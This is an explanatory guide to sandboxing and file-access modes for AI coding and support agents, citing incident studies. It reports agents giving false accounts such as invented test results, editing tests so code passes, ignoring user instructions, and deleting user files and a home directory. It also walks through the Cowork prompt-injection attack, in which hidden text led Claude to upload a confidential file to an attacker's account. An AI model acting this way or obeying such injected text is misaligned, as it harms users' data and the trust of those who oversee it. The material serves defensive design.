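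Some setups without a workspace still keep data between conversations or tasks. OpenClaw's public-agent sample uses one sandbox per agent, so conversations with different strangers share it. This matters little while the agent has no file tools, but an operator who adds `read` should set the sandbox's `scope` to `"session"` so that one stranger's attachment isn't stored in a directory used for another stranger's conversation. Developers can also reuse a container for the API's code execution tool for up to 30 days, and Anthropic retains the container's data for up to 30 days.

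Each model request also resends the conversation so far, including the prompt. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and each tool call with its result adds 500. The three model requests for Mei Davis's ticket then carry 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens, or 4,500 in total. With a prompt of *p* tokens and *r* more per step, *n* requests carry *np* + *rn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens, or 247,500 for 30 requests. An agent with a workspace resends its conversation too, but it can leave bulky material on disk and read a few lines at a time. An agent with a scratch directory can do the same once someone has copied the material in, but for 200 invoices that change every week, mounting the folder read-only is simpler.

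### Data that is already in the request

An agent without workspace access can disclose only data that reaches it in other ways. Anthropic says an attacker can trick Claude in claude.ai into leaking data from the prompt, the user's project or an active connection. These sources may still contain a lot of sensitive data. For example, a support ticket can include a home address, and an attached contract is still confidential after it is copied to the scratch directory.

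After Claude has used a person's linked accounts through its Personal Finance feature, it may no longer be able to run code in that chat. Anthropic's help page gives no reason, but the restriction presumably keeps financial data away from an environment that could send it elsewhere.

Credentials need the same care. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out that code written by an agent can read any credentials in its environment. It recommends a broker, a program outside the sandbox that adds the secret to approved requests as they leave. In the ticket example, the harness acts as the broker. If an operator puts the shop's API key in the scratch directory, the agent can read it in any workspace mode.

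A lookup tool can also disclose another customer's data. The simulated shop's rules require the agent to refuse requests about anyone but the current customer, but they are only text in the prompt, and the model might not follow them. For Mei Davis's ticket, the harness could compare the customer ID from step 2 with the one in the order record, and withhold the record from the model if they differ.

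### Changes to remote data

An agent without workspace access can still cause side effects. Seven of the 15 tools in the simulated shop change its database, allowing an agent to cancel an order, redirect a parcel or return goods. Leaving out the workspace does not affect these actions, which are often the purpose of the task. Yao and colleagues score an agent partly by whether the database ends in the correct state.

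The shop's rules require the agent to describe each change and get an explicit "yes" from the customer before making it. The exchange tool checks that the order exists, that the shop has delivered it and that the replacement is available, but not that the customer has agreed. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could return an item without asking and still receive full marks.

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, saw such an instruction fail in February 2026. She had told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting on her email. Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that the agent began deleting her inbox anyway, and that she had to run to her computer because she could not stop it from her phone. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes the event more cautiously as an attempt to delete emails.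 By Yue's account, the agent lost the instruction during context compaction, in which a harness shortens a long conversation to make room.

An agent can also affect strangers without access to any project files. In July 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. It needed only a web form to do this.

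Statelessness creates a further problem when a request fails halfway. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) consider an agent that tries to buy an item, but the request times out. The purchase may have gone through, so trying again could buy a second item. An agent that starts afresh has no record of the first attempt. The usual remedy is to send the same identifier with each attempt so that the service can detect a repeat. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may instead change the details of the request or switch tools, which leaves the service without a matching identifier. The harness or the service therefore has to keep the record. The shop's exchange tool has a simple safeguard: it accepts only orders with the status "delivered" and then changes the status, so the same call fails the second time.

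Deleting the container does not undo any of this. Revoking an agent's credential blocks its future requests but does not cancel requests a service has already accepted, and no one can recall information that a recipient already has.

The best protection is to restrict the remote tools as strictly as the files. Mei Davis's question needs two lookup tools, so the harness should not offer the other 13. OpenClaw's tool policy can allow some remote tools supplied through MCP and deny others. One of its examples allows a tool that reads documents but denies every tool on the same server whose name begins with "delete". But a tool's name doesn't guarantee what it does, and Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool can begin forwarding data to an outside service without any change to its name or inputs. If the shop can issue a key that permits only lookups, the operator should use that as well, because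 the shop will then refuse a cancellation even if the harness lets the call through.

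## Read-only access: analysis, review and planning

Many tasks require reading a project's files but not changing them. An agent might find the cause of a crash, review a colleague's code or work out which supplier charged the most. It produces an explanation, a list or a chart, and the owner expects the original files to stay the same.

| Task | What the agent reads | What it produces | Where it needs to write |
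|---|---|---|---|
| Log analysis | log files | the likely cause of a failure | usually nowhere |
| Data analysis | data files | tables and charts | an output folder |
| Code review | source code and the proposed change | comments | a temporary directory, if it runs the tests |
| Security audit | source code and configuration | a list of weaknesses | a temporary directory, if it runs scanning tools |
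| Questions about a codebase | source code | an answer | nowhere |
| Planning a change | source code | a plan | nowhere |

Some log analysis doesn't need a mount. An example in OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* puts the last 200 lines of a log into Codex's prompt and asks for the likely root cause. That works if the cause appears in those lines, but if the trouble began earlier, the agent has to search the whole log.

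Planning and review often come just before a task that needs write access. In another of OpenAI's examples, the user runs one command to have Codex review a change for race conditions (bugs that depend on the timing of two operations), then a second to resume the session and have Codex fix them. Only the second command needs write access, and the user can read the findings before running it.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* also recommends `read-only` for any folder without version control, presumably because nothing there keeps earlier versions of the files.

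### A data analysis with a separate output folder

OpenClaw's sample research agent works with three folders:

| Folder on the host | Path inside the sandbox | Access |
|---|---|---|
| `/srv/openclaw/research-workspace` (the main workspace) | `/workspace` | read-write |
| `/srv/shared/reference` | `/reference` | read-only |
| `/srv/shared/drafts` | `/drafts` | read-write |

The reference and drafts folders are outside the agent's workspace, so OpenClaw mounts them only if the operator sets `dangerouslyAllowExternalBindSources` to `true`. According to OpenClaw, the checks on credential folders and Docker's socket still apply when this setting is on.

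Suppose the owner keeps the two hundred invoices in the reference folder and asks for the March totals by supplier. The agent writes a script to `/drafts/totals.py`:

```python
import csv
from collections import Counter
from pathlib import Path

totals, missing = Counter(), []
for path in sorted(Path("/reference").glob("*.txt")):
    lines = path.read_text().splitlines()
    invoice = dict(l.split(": ", 1) for l in lines if ": " in l)
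    if not invoice["Date"].startswith("2026-03"):
        continue
    if "Total" in invoice:
        totals[invoice["Supplier"]] += float(invoice["Total"])
    else:
        missing.append(path.name)

with open("/drafts/march.csv", "w", newline="") as out:
    csv.writer(out).writerows(totals.most_common())
Path("/drafts/missing.txt").write_text("\n".join(missing))
```

The agent runs the script with `exec`, reads `march.csv` and names the supplier in the first row. A second script can draw the totals as a bar chart and save it in `/drafts`. The invoice without a total, `0312.txt`, is listed in `missing.txt` for the owner to deal with. If the agent tries to add the total to the invoice, the kernel blocks the write.

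In this example the agent's main workspace is writable, so the agent as a whole isn't read-only. The invoice analysis doesn't need that workspace. For an analysis like this one, setting `workspaceAccess` to `none` seems best, because it would hide the main workspace, leave the two extra mounts unchanged and give the agent a private scratch directory. Setting it to `ro` would be less convenient, because the agent would lose its file-writing tools and have to create its script through the shell.

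The sandbox's `scope` must also be `"agent"` or `"session"`. With `"shared"`, OpenClaw ignores the mounts configured for a single agent, so the script would have no `/reference` folder.

Claude Desktop's third-party version supports the same arrangement. In Anthropic's example, an administrator allows two folders, `~/Documents/Claude` for work and a shared reference folder with its mode set to `ro`.

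If the owner corrects several invoices while the script is running, the totals may mix old and new figures. An analysis that must be repeatable should therefore use a fixed copy of the data.

### Tools that write while they read

Although the purpose of this analysis is to read, a rule against all writing would break it in several places. Many shell commands discard error messages by sending them to `/dev/null`, which a program has to open for writing. Matplotlib, a common Python charting library, needs a directory for its cache of fonts and settings. A Jupyter notebook stores its charts in the notebook file, so saving the results changes the file. SQLite, which keeps a whole database in one file, may have to create helper files next to a database just to read it.

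Software projects need even more writable space. OpenClaw lists the files that development tools leave in a project to exclude them from the agent's results. The list includes caches from the test runner Vitest, browsers Playwright downloads for testing web pages, packages pnpm installs, compiler output and lock files. Anthropic notes that `kubectl`, `terraform` and `npm` may need to write outside the project folder.

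These failures vary in severity. Python silently skips caching compiled code if it can't write the cache, and the test runner pytest prints a warning and continues. But a test that creates a temporary file fails. In *Windows permissions issue*, a Codex user reports on OpenAI's forum that a test suite ran normally by hand but couldn't finish under Codex because the tests couldn't write their temporary files. Moving the files into the project or to a new folder didn't help. An agent reviewing code might mistake such a failure for a bug in the code.

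The usual solution is a writable directory elsewhere. Many programs put temporary files wherever the `TMPDIR` environment variable points, and Matplotlib has a similar variable, `MPLCONFIGDIR`. If a tool has to write next to the source code, the agent can copy the code to the writable directory and run the tool there. Even strict sandboxes usually allow some writes. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's sandboxed version of OpenClaw, keeps system folders read-only but permits writes to `/sandbox`, `/tmp` and `/dev/null`, according to NVIDIA's *How do I prevent an AI coding agent from reading my SSH* (2026).

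### Read-only modes in OpenClaw and Codex

The two products differ most in how they treat commands and temporary files.

| | OpenClaw `ro` | Codex `read-only` |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace files | readable at `/agent` | readable in their usual place |
| File-editing tools | off | need approval |
| Shell commands | available if the tool policy allows `exec` | read-only unless the user approves more |
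| Temporary files | possible wherever the sandbox has another writable path | no writable directory by default |
| Network | off by default | off unless the user approves access |

Codex's `read-only` mode requires approval for commands, but commands that only read can apparently run inside the sandbox without it. In OpenAI's sample log of `codex exec`, which is read-only by default, Codex runs `bash -lc ls` to list a folder.

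Codex's newer profiles make the system's temporary directories writable under `:workspace` but not under `:read-only`. Someone who wants Codex to analyze the invoices can define a profile between the two, adapted here from a read-only sample by OpenAI:

```toml
default_permissions = "analysis"

[permissions.analysis.filesystem]
":minimal" = "read"
":tmpdir" = "write"
"~/reports" = "write"
glob_scan_max_depth = 3

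[permissions.analysis.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"." = "read"
"**/*.env" = "deny"

[permissions.analysis.network]
enabled = false
```

Codex can then read the workspace and the system files that common tools need, but it can write only to `~/reports` and the temporary directory. It cannot open `.env` files, although on Linux and Windows the search for them may stop at the depth set by `glob_scan_max_depth`, so a secret in a deeper folder needs its own `deny` rule.

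Profiles do not combine with Codex's older settings. If the user also passes `--sandbox read-only` as an extra precaution, Codex ignores the profile, including the rule that hides `.env` files.

In OpenClaw, a code review that runs tests may work better under `none` than under `ro`, because `none`, unlike `ro`, lets test tools create their caches in a private Git checkout.

People who review other people's code face a further risk when they open the folder. Anthropic describes a developer who downloaded a repository to review a proposed change. The repository contained a settings file with a hook that ran an attacker's command. Claude Code read the file at startup, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder, so the command ran automatically. Anthropic received three such reports between mid-2025 and January 2026, and changed Claude Code to read project settings only after the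 user accepts the trust prompt.

### Unattended jobs

Continuous integration (CI) systems run jobs automatically, for example whenever someone proposes a change to a project, so nobody is there to answer an approval prompt. For these jobs, OpenAI recommends running Codex with `--sandbox read-only` and `--ask-for-approval never`. If a task needs write access, Codex does what it can without it.

A read-only agent's output can still be saved to a file. In one of OpenAI's examples, `codex exec` writes release notes for the last ten commits, and the command line saves them as `release-notes.md`. The agent needs no write access because a program outside the sandbox creates the file. Codex can also save its last message itself with the `-o` option. By default, `codex exec` does not run outside a Git repository, to prevent destructive changes. The invoices are not in one, so their owner would have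 to add `--skip-git-repo-check`, which seems safe enough for a read-only job.

An agent's answer can itself leak data. In another OpenAI example, a chain of programs fetches the log of a failed CI run, has Codex summarize it in five bullet points and posts the summary as a comment on the proposed change. Codex needs neither network access for its commands nor a GitHub password. But if Codex follows instructions injected into the log and quotes a confidential file, the next program will post the quotation, possibly on a public page. To catch this, someone could read the summary before it is posted. The `--output-schema` option, which requires an answer in a fixed format, also helps if each field permits only a few values, but not if the format includes free text.

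OpenAI also warns against storing the API key in a job-wide environment variable when the job runs code from the repository, because build scripts and tests can read it. Making the workspace read-only does not hide the variable.

### How Claude Cowork uploaded a user's files

Two days after Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026, a security company demonstrated the file theft in PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. The demonstration went as follows:

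1. The victim connects Cowork to a folder of confidential real estate documents.
2. The victim uploads a Word document from the internet that looks like a skill for analyzing such documents. It also contains instructions in white, 1-point text, which a person cannot see.
3. The victim asks Claude to analyze the folder with the skill, and Claude reads the hidden text along with the rest.
4. The hidden text tells Claude to upload the largest available file to Anthropic's file service with `curl`, a program that sends web requests. It supplies the attacker's own API key.
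5. Claude runs the command without asking for approval, and a loan estimate arrives in the attacker's Anthropic account. The attacker can now ask Claude about its contents, which include financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

In Anthropic's account, the malicious file was in the mounted folder, while in PromptArmor's, the victim uploaded it separately. The difference matters little because, as PromptArmor notes, the same instructions could come from a web page or a connected service.

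Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, points out that Cowork had a list of approved domains to prevent this kind of theft. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the route through Anthropic's own domain in October 2025, for Claude's code execution tool, according to *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack* (Underhill, 2025). PromptArmor says Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw but not fixed it when Cowork came out.

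PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, but a similar attack also got Claude Opus 4.5 to upload customer records. Later models resist such attacks much better. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of prompt injections, single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time, while an attacker who could adapt and try 100 times succeeded 5–6% of the time. Someone who can plant many malicious files may therefore still succeed eventually.

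To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy that accepts only the session's own token, so it rejects the attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. It runs inside Cowork's virtual machine because a request from Cowork looks like any other customer's request once it reaches the servers.

Anthropic concluded that permitting a domain grants every function available there. Its engineers had thought of the list of permitted domains as places Claude could contact, but one of them accepted file uploads to any account. The proxy closes that route for that domain only. If an administrator permits a code-sharing site, for example, an attacker may be able to supply a key to an account there.

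### Integrity without confidentiality

A read-only mount would not have stopped the upload, because `curl` only had to read the loan estimate. Such a mount protects files against unauthorized changes (integrity) but not against unauthorized disclosure (confidentiality).

Read-only access protects the integrity of the source files, but not of the agent's report. Hidden instructions in an invoice could lead the agent to leave one supplier out of the totals. All two hundred invoices would remain intact, but the report would be wrong. The owner can catch this by checking a few totals by hand and reading the script, which is easier when the script is in the output folder.

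In its current advice for Cowork, Anthropic says that an injection can succeed only if Claude reads content from outside the sources the user trusts and can take an action that harms the user. Read-only access prevents some harmful actions, but not uploads. An owner who wants to protect confidential files therefore has to limit what the agent can read and where it can send data.

### Narrow the folder, remove secrets and restrict the network

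The owner should mount the smallest folder that contains what the agent needs. For a question about March, the agent needs only the March invoices, so a successful attack can expose only that month's invoices. Anthropic recommends a dedicated working folder for Cowork. It also advises Claude Desktop administrators not to allow access to a user's whole home folder, even as read-only, because it holds SSH keys, which give access to other computers.

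Limiting an agent to a narrow folder reduces disclosure only if the agent can't read outside it. In Claude Desktop's Code sessions, shell commands can read files beyond the permitted folders unless the administrator hides them with the `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting. Sandboxes can also fail. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* that researchers got Cowork to access Mac files outside its sandbox, a problem Anthropic has partially mitigated.

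Secrets should be kept outside the workspace, but they turn up in unexpected files. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 6,145 agent configuration files from public GitHub repositories and found text resembling credentials in 3.18% of them. Some matches may be harmless examples, but agents read these files routinely. Git history can also contain secrets, because a password deleted from the current version remains in earlier commits. OpenClaw's private checkout reduces this exposure by leaving out other branches and the host's credential helpers. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it installs a project's dependencies and removes them before the agent starts.

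The March totals and most code reviews require no network access for commands. When a task needs it, the owner should list only the necessary domains and consider what each one lets a stranger do. OpenAI's read-only sample profile permits `api.openai.com`, which also accepts file uploads. Unless something checks whose key a request carries, allowing that domain may permit the same kind of theft as in Cowork, so the analysis profile above leaves it out.

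Network rules for commands may not cover the agent's other tools. In Cowork, they do not apply to web search, web fetch or MCP servers. Codex has a separate `web_search` setting. By default, its searches return results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages, but OpenAI still advises treating those results as untrusted. Setting `web_search` to `"disabled"` turns the tool off for jobs that don't need it.

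## Read-write access: writing and running code

An agent that writes code has to change files and then run them to find out whether the change works. Suppose the owner of the invoices now keeps the totals script in a small Git project with a few tests. Some suppliers have started to write amounts as `1,450.00`, and the script crashes on them because of this function:

```python
def amount(text):
    return float(text)
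```

The three tests call it with `1200.00`, `1,450.00` and `1.450,00`, which is how a German supplier writes 1,450. The owner asks the agent to make all three pass.

### A bug fix from start to finish

| Step | What the agent does | Result | With a read-only workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | runs the tests | two fail, because Python cannot convert the text to a number | works |
| 2 | reads `totals.py` | the code of `amount` | works |
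| 3 | edits `amount` to remove commas first | a new version of the file | fails |
| 4 | runs the tests | one fails, because `1.450,00` gives 1.45 | tests only the old code |
| 5 | edits `amount` to treat the last separator as the decimal point | a new version of the file | fails |
| 6 | runs the tests | all pass | tests only the old code |

The function now looks like this:

```python
def amount(text):
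    if text.rfind(",") > text.rfind("."):
        text = text.replace(".", "").replace(",", ".")
    else:
        text = text.replace(",", "")
    return float(text)
```

The edit in step 3 looks reasonable and stops the crash, but it turns a German invoice for 1,450 euros into one for 1.45 euros. The agent found this out by running the edited code. A good model might have foreseen the problem in a function this small, but in a large project it has to foresee much more. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes Claude Code as editing multiple files and running commands to verify its work.

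With a read-only workspace, the agent gets as far as step 2. It can then deliver a patch, a text that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add:

```diff
--- a/totals.py
+++ b/totals.py
@@ -1,2 +1,2 @@
 def amount(text):
-    return float(text)
+    return float(text.replace(",", ""))
```

The owner saves this text, applies it with `git apply`, runs the tests and pastes the failure back into the chat, so each round of the loop now needs a person. The model also has to reproduce the surrounding lines exactly, or Git rejects the patch. An owner who skips the tests ends up worse off than before, because a wrong total of 1.45 in a long table is harder to notice than a crash.

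An untested patch can be enough if a CI system tests every proposed change, because those tests will catch the German invoice error a few minutes later. An agent with a scratch directory can also copy the project there and run the whole edit-and-test loop on the copy, which is a simple form of staging.

A patch can pass its tests and still contain bugs. The final version of `amount` parses `1,450`, which has no decimal part, as 1.45, and none of the three tests covers that case.

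### 290 reports of agents misusing files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed record of what goes wrong when agents have access to files. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent act without approval prompts.) The paper collects 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 are GitHub issues, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blog posts and the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalog of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, including Claude Code with 97 and Codex with 61. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

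They sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They analyzed 100 reports by hand to define their labels, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed the agent's work. The figures on harm come from the 207 incidents and exploits, and each percentage leaves out reports that lack the relevant information.

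| | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| **What the agent did** | |
| Overwrote or otherwise wrongly wrote files | 44% |
| Deleted files | 39% |
| Leaked secrets | 17% |
| **Where the harm occurred** | |
| Outside the project | 42% |
| **Whether the user could recover** | |
| Easily, for example with `git checkout` | 31% |
| With substantial effort, for example from backups | 29% |
| Not at all, or only in part | 40% |

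Agents wrote files wrongly by, for example, replacing source code with placeholders, emptying files, or replacing real data with invented data. The 40% consists of 23% with total loss, such as personal files without a backup, and 17% with partial loss, such as work not yet committed to Git.

In 42% of the reports, the harm reached outside the project, to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%). Limiting writes to the workspace could have prevented the harm to system files and the user's other files, or at most about 29% of the reports. It would not stop an agent from reading a secret and sending it away, or prevent harm inside the project, which accounts for the other 58% of reports.

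Agents rarely drew attention to the damage. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and in another 11% it gave a false account, such as invented test results. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but 10% noticed only later, which can happen when an agent deletes code and the error messages disappear with it.

### What caused the harm

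Zhong and colleagues traced causes in all 290 reports. The harness contributed to 218, the model to 168 and the user's review of the agent's actions to 105. Many reports had more than one of these causes.

In 130 reports, the model did something the user didn't intend. Some agents deleted files they were supposed to archive. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. Another tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell replaces an unescaped `~` with the path of that directory. Prompt injection played a part in only 21 reports, though the true share is probably higher because it often goes unnoticed. Even so, ordinary mistakes alone are reason enough to limit write access.

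Some agents changed the tests instead of fixing the code. An agent working on `amount` could do the same by changing the expected result for the German invoice to 1.45. An owner who uses Codex's permission profiles can prevent this by setting the test folder to `read`, but must then write any new tests without the agent.

Instructions were weak protection. In 56 reports, the model did not follow an explicit instruction from the user. In 28 of these, context compaction had removed the instruction, as Summer Yue said happened with her OpenClaw agent. A better model would not solve the problem in those 28 cases.

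Among the reports of harness failures, 77 involve a shell command that got around a restriction on the built-in file tools. Another 52 involve filters that check the text of a command, which fail because a program can delete a file in many ways without using `rm`. In 41 reports, sandboxes blocked legitimate work, such as test suites and builds, or left the files inside them unprotected. One of these failures can lead to another. A Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

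The study is better evidence of how agents do damage than of how often they do it. Its numbers don't give a failure rate per task because nobody counted the tasks that agents completed without trouble. With millions of users, 290 reports could reflect a very low rate. The counts don't rank the products either, since Claude Code may have more reports than Cursor because it has more users or because its users file more issues on GitHub. People are also more likely to write about a lost home directory than about one damaged file.

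### 48,000 files deleted through Windows junctions

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The post has since disappeared. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the project was software for analyzing historical stock-options data, and the agent had completed most of its repair tasks before the deletion.

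Antipov (2026) gives the most detailed account in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script left the junctions in place but followed them into the live project and deleted files there. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were in the old mirror.

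The script also damaged the `.git` folder, and the developer had no current copy of the project on a remote server. The agent reported the problem ("Craig, stop and read. I broke something") after the script had already finished. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

Restricting writes to the workspace would probably not have saved the files. The agent's task was to repair the project, so the live files were presumably in its workspace, where it could still have deleted them. Deleting the old mirror required write access only to the mirror, so the live project could have been read-only. Each deletion through a junction would then have failed, provided the sandbox resolved links before checking the path.

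Even that setup was harder to get on the developer's system than on Linux or macOS. Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not work on Windows without WSL2, a feature that runs Linux inside Windows. The sandbox in Zed, a code editor with its own agent, also works on Windows only inside WSL, according to Zed's documentation page *Sandboxing*. The page warns that for projects stored on the Windows drive, commands might be able to write outside the permitted folders. Zed's developers tried to exploit this and could not, but they do not guarantee that it is impossible.

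### A 700 GB home directory

A month earlier, Guillemot (2026), in *Bad news*, described losing a home directory to a script meant to make deletion safe. Guillemot, a developer, was tired of agents filling the temporary directory `/tmp` with gigabytes of data and asked Anthropic's Claude Fable for a way to give each agent its own disposable part of the directory. After Guillemot called the resulting script too complicated, the model began an unrequested critical review of its own design. The review triggered Anthropic's safety classifier, and Claude Code switched to a less capable model, Opus 5, and then to Opus 4.8.

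Opus 4.8 correctly warned that a symbolic link in `/tmp` could lead a cleanup script to files elsewhere. It wrote a script meant to delete only things in `/tmp`. To prove that the script would refuse any other target, the model told it to delete the home directory. The script deleted the home directory, and the only folder it failed to delete was `/tmp`. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the developer lost 700 GB of data, including a week's work.

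Guillemot recovered many files from GitHub, and Codex pieced others together from fragments that survived in Git data, session logs and `/tmp`.

Here a workspace-only write boundary would have prevented nearly all the damage. The job needed write access to `/tmp` and a folder for the script, and the kernel would have blocked deletions anywhere else. But the sandbox might also have hidden the bug, because the home directory would have survived and the test would have appeared to pass. The owner might then have installed the faulty script as a regular cleanup job outside the sandbox. A safer test would create a throwaway folder inside the workspace, point the script at it and check that the script itself refuses to delete it.

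Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a similar pattern, a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. This happened most often when users ran Codex with full access and no sandbox. The model tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that holds the home directory's path, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Codex's `workspace-write` mode would block that deletion for the same reason, as long as the workspace is a folder inside the home directory and not the home directory itself.

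### Files that other programs run later

A write boundary limits where an agent's commands can write during a session, but not what happens when a program outside the sandbox later runs something the agent wrote. For example, an agent can add a line to the project's `Makefile`, a file of build instructions, without breaking any sandbox rule. The line can do little inside the sandbox, but when the owner later runs `make` in an ordinary terminal, it runs with all the owner's rights, including access to SSH keys and the network.

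Many files in a software project work this way:

| File | When its code runs |
|---|---|
| Git hooks in `.git/hooks/` | when someone commits, pushes or takes certain other actions in Git |
| `Makefile`, `package.json`, `Cargo.toml` | when someone builds or installs the project |
| CI files in `.github/workflows/` | when someone pushes the project to GitHub |
| Editor settings such as `.vscode/tasks.json` | in some cases, when someone opens the project |
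| Rust procedural macros, which are code that generates code | when the editor analyzes the project |

The CI files are especially sensitive because CI servers often hold keys for publishing software that were never in the owner's sandbox. The macros are an example from Zed, whose sandbox covers the agent's terminal commands but not the editor's analysis tools, so having the project open can be enough to run a macro the agent wrote.

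An agent can cause this harm deliberately, after a prompt injection, or by writing a careless cleanup command into a build file. Zhong and colleagues cite three reports in which agents with write access to a project changed the editor's security settings.

In Docker's agent sandboxes, the agent can change anything in the workspace without a prompt, and the changes appear on the host immediately. Docker's *Workspace trust* recommends treating the changes like a proposed change from an untrusted contributor and reviewing them before running any code the agent touched. `git diff` shows most of them but never shows Git hooks, which are inside `.git`, so Docker suggests listing the hooks separately with `ls -la .git/hooks/`. `git diff` also leaves out new files that Git doesn't track yet, so the owner should also run `git status --ignored`, which lists both those files and the ones the project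 tells Git to ignore.

Docker's `--branch` option puts the agent's work on a separate Git branch, which makes it easier to compare with the original. Docker describes this as a convenience, not a security boundary, because the sandbox still mounts the whole repository and the agent can still write a Git hook.

Someone reviewing two thousand changed lines will probably not read them all carefully. It makes sense to start with the files in the table, since there are usually few of them and a mistake in one can take effect before anyone knowingly runs the new code.

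### Folders that stay read-only in a writable workspace

Codex removes part of this risk without relying on a review. According to OpenAI, the folders `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` and their contents stay read-only in `workspace-write` mode. Protecting `.git` prevents the agent from installing a hook or damaging the project's history. The other two can hold settings and skills for Codex, so an agent that could write to them might loosen its own restrictions or leave instructions for later sessions. OpenAI lists `.codex` and `.agents` as protected when they exist as directories, so an owner can create empty ones before the session starts.

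Codex therefore cannot commit its own work inside the sandbox, since a commit writes to `.git`. The owner has to make the commit or approve a command that runs with fewer limits. For the invoice project this is a minor inconvenience, and the owner can read the diff before committing.

Zed protects `.git` even more firmly, blocking sandboxed commands from writing there even if the user has approved writing anywhere else on the disk. Its documentation describes a way around this protection. An agent can create a submodule, which is a Git project inside the project, and completely control its Git settings. Those settings can name a program that Git may run the next time the user types a Git command in an ordinary terminal. Some terminals call Git every time they display a new prompt, so the program may run without the user typing anything. On Linux, Zed also fixes its list of protected files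 when the sandbox starts, so an agent could create a `.git` folder in a folder that is not yet a Git project.

Codex keeps build files, CI files and most editor settings writable, which is reasonable because changing them is often the task. An agent asked to add a library, for example, almost always has to edit `package.json` or its equivalent. If a project's build files seldom change, the owner could set them to `read` in a Codex profile and lift the rule when necessary. The owner still needs Docker's review for everything else.

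### Write access without deletion

The `read-write-no-delete` mode in Anthropic's Claude Cowork lets the agent add and change files but not delete them. Cowork's users often have no programming experience and should not have to judge shell commands.

The mode would stop a script like the one that followed the Windows junctions, but it would also have stopped the intended task, which was to delete an old copy. It suits an agent that adds to a folder, such as one that writes a summary next to each invoice.

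It still allows overwriting, and an agent that replaces an invoice with an empty file destroys the contents as completely as if it had deleted the invoice. Wrongly written files are slightly more common than deletions in the 290 reports, at 44% against 39%. They can also be harder to notice, because the file is still there under the same name. A plausible but wrong total in an invoice might go unnoticed for months.

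Renaming is hard to handle in a mode that forbids deletion. Moving one file onto the name of another destroys the file that had that name, so the mode has to block such moves too. But many programs save a document by writing a new file and moving it over the old one, and they would then fail to save.

A ban on deletion is mostly impractical for programming. Compilers and test tools remove their temporary files, and Git deletes files whenever someone switches to a branch that doesn't contain them. A coding agent needs ordinary write access and a way to restore old versions.

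### From approval prompts to a writable boundary

Claude Code originally let the agent read freely but asked the user before every write, shell command and network request. Under those rules, the fix to `amount` triggers five prompts, two for edits and three for test runs, unless the user has told Claude Code to stop asking about some of these actions. Anthropic reports that users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them, and that this fatigue appeared within weeks of the launch.

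The 93% approval rate that Anthropic measured does not by itself prove that users are careless, because most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless and an attentive user might approve nearly as much. The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected suggest that prompts also often fail to show what a command will do. In one example, a user asks Codex to replace a word in a file outside the project. The prompt shows a long shell command with error handling around the actual edit, and offers to stop asking about `sed -i`. Accepting that offer would let the agent edit any file in place with `sed`. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` is short but no more informative, because the effects depend on what the script contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports. In another 80, the agent's actions went ahead with automatic approval.

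Anthropic's solution was a sandbox with a fixed boundary. Commands can read files and write inside the workspace without approval, and network access is off by default. In Anthropic's internal use, this cut the number of prompts by 84%. The bug fix no longer needs its five prompts, because the edits and tests stay inside the workspace. Most of the remaining prompts are for actions outside it, such as a download or a write to another folder, which a person has the most reason to review.

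The 84% figure measures interruptions, not harm or how carefully users read the remaining prompts. A careless approval is now riskier because it may let a command run with no sandbox at all. Under the old rules, users had at least a chance to stop the agent from deleting the project's files, but now the agent can do that without asking. The change still seems worthwhile for most people, since a check that they approve without reading protects very little, but it makes recovery more important.

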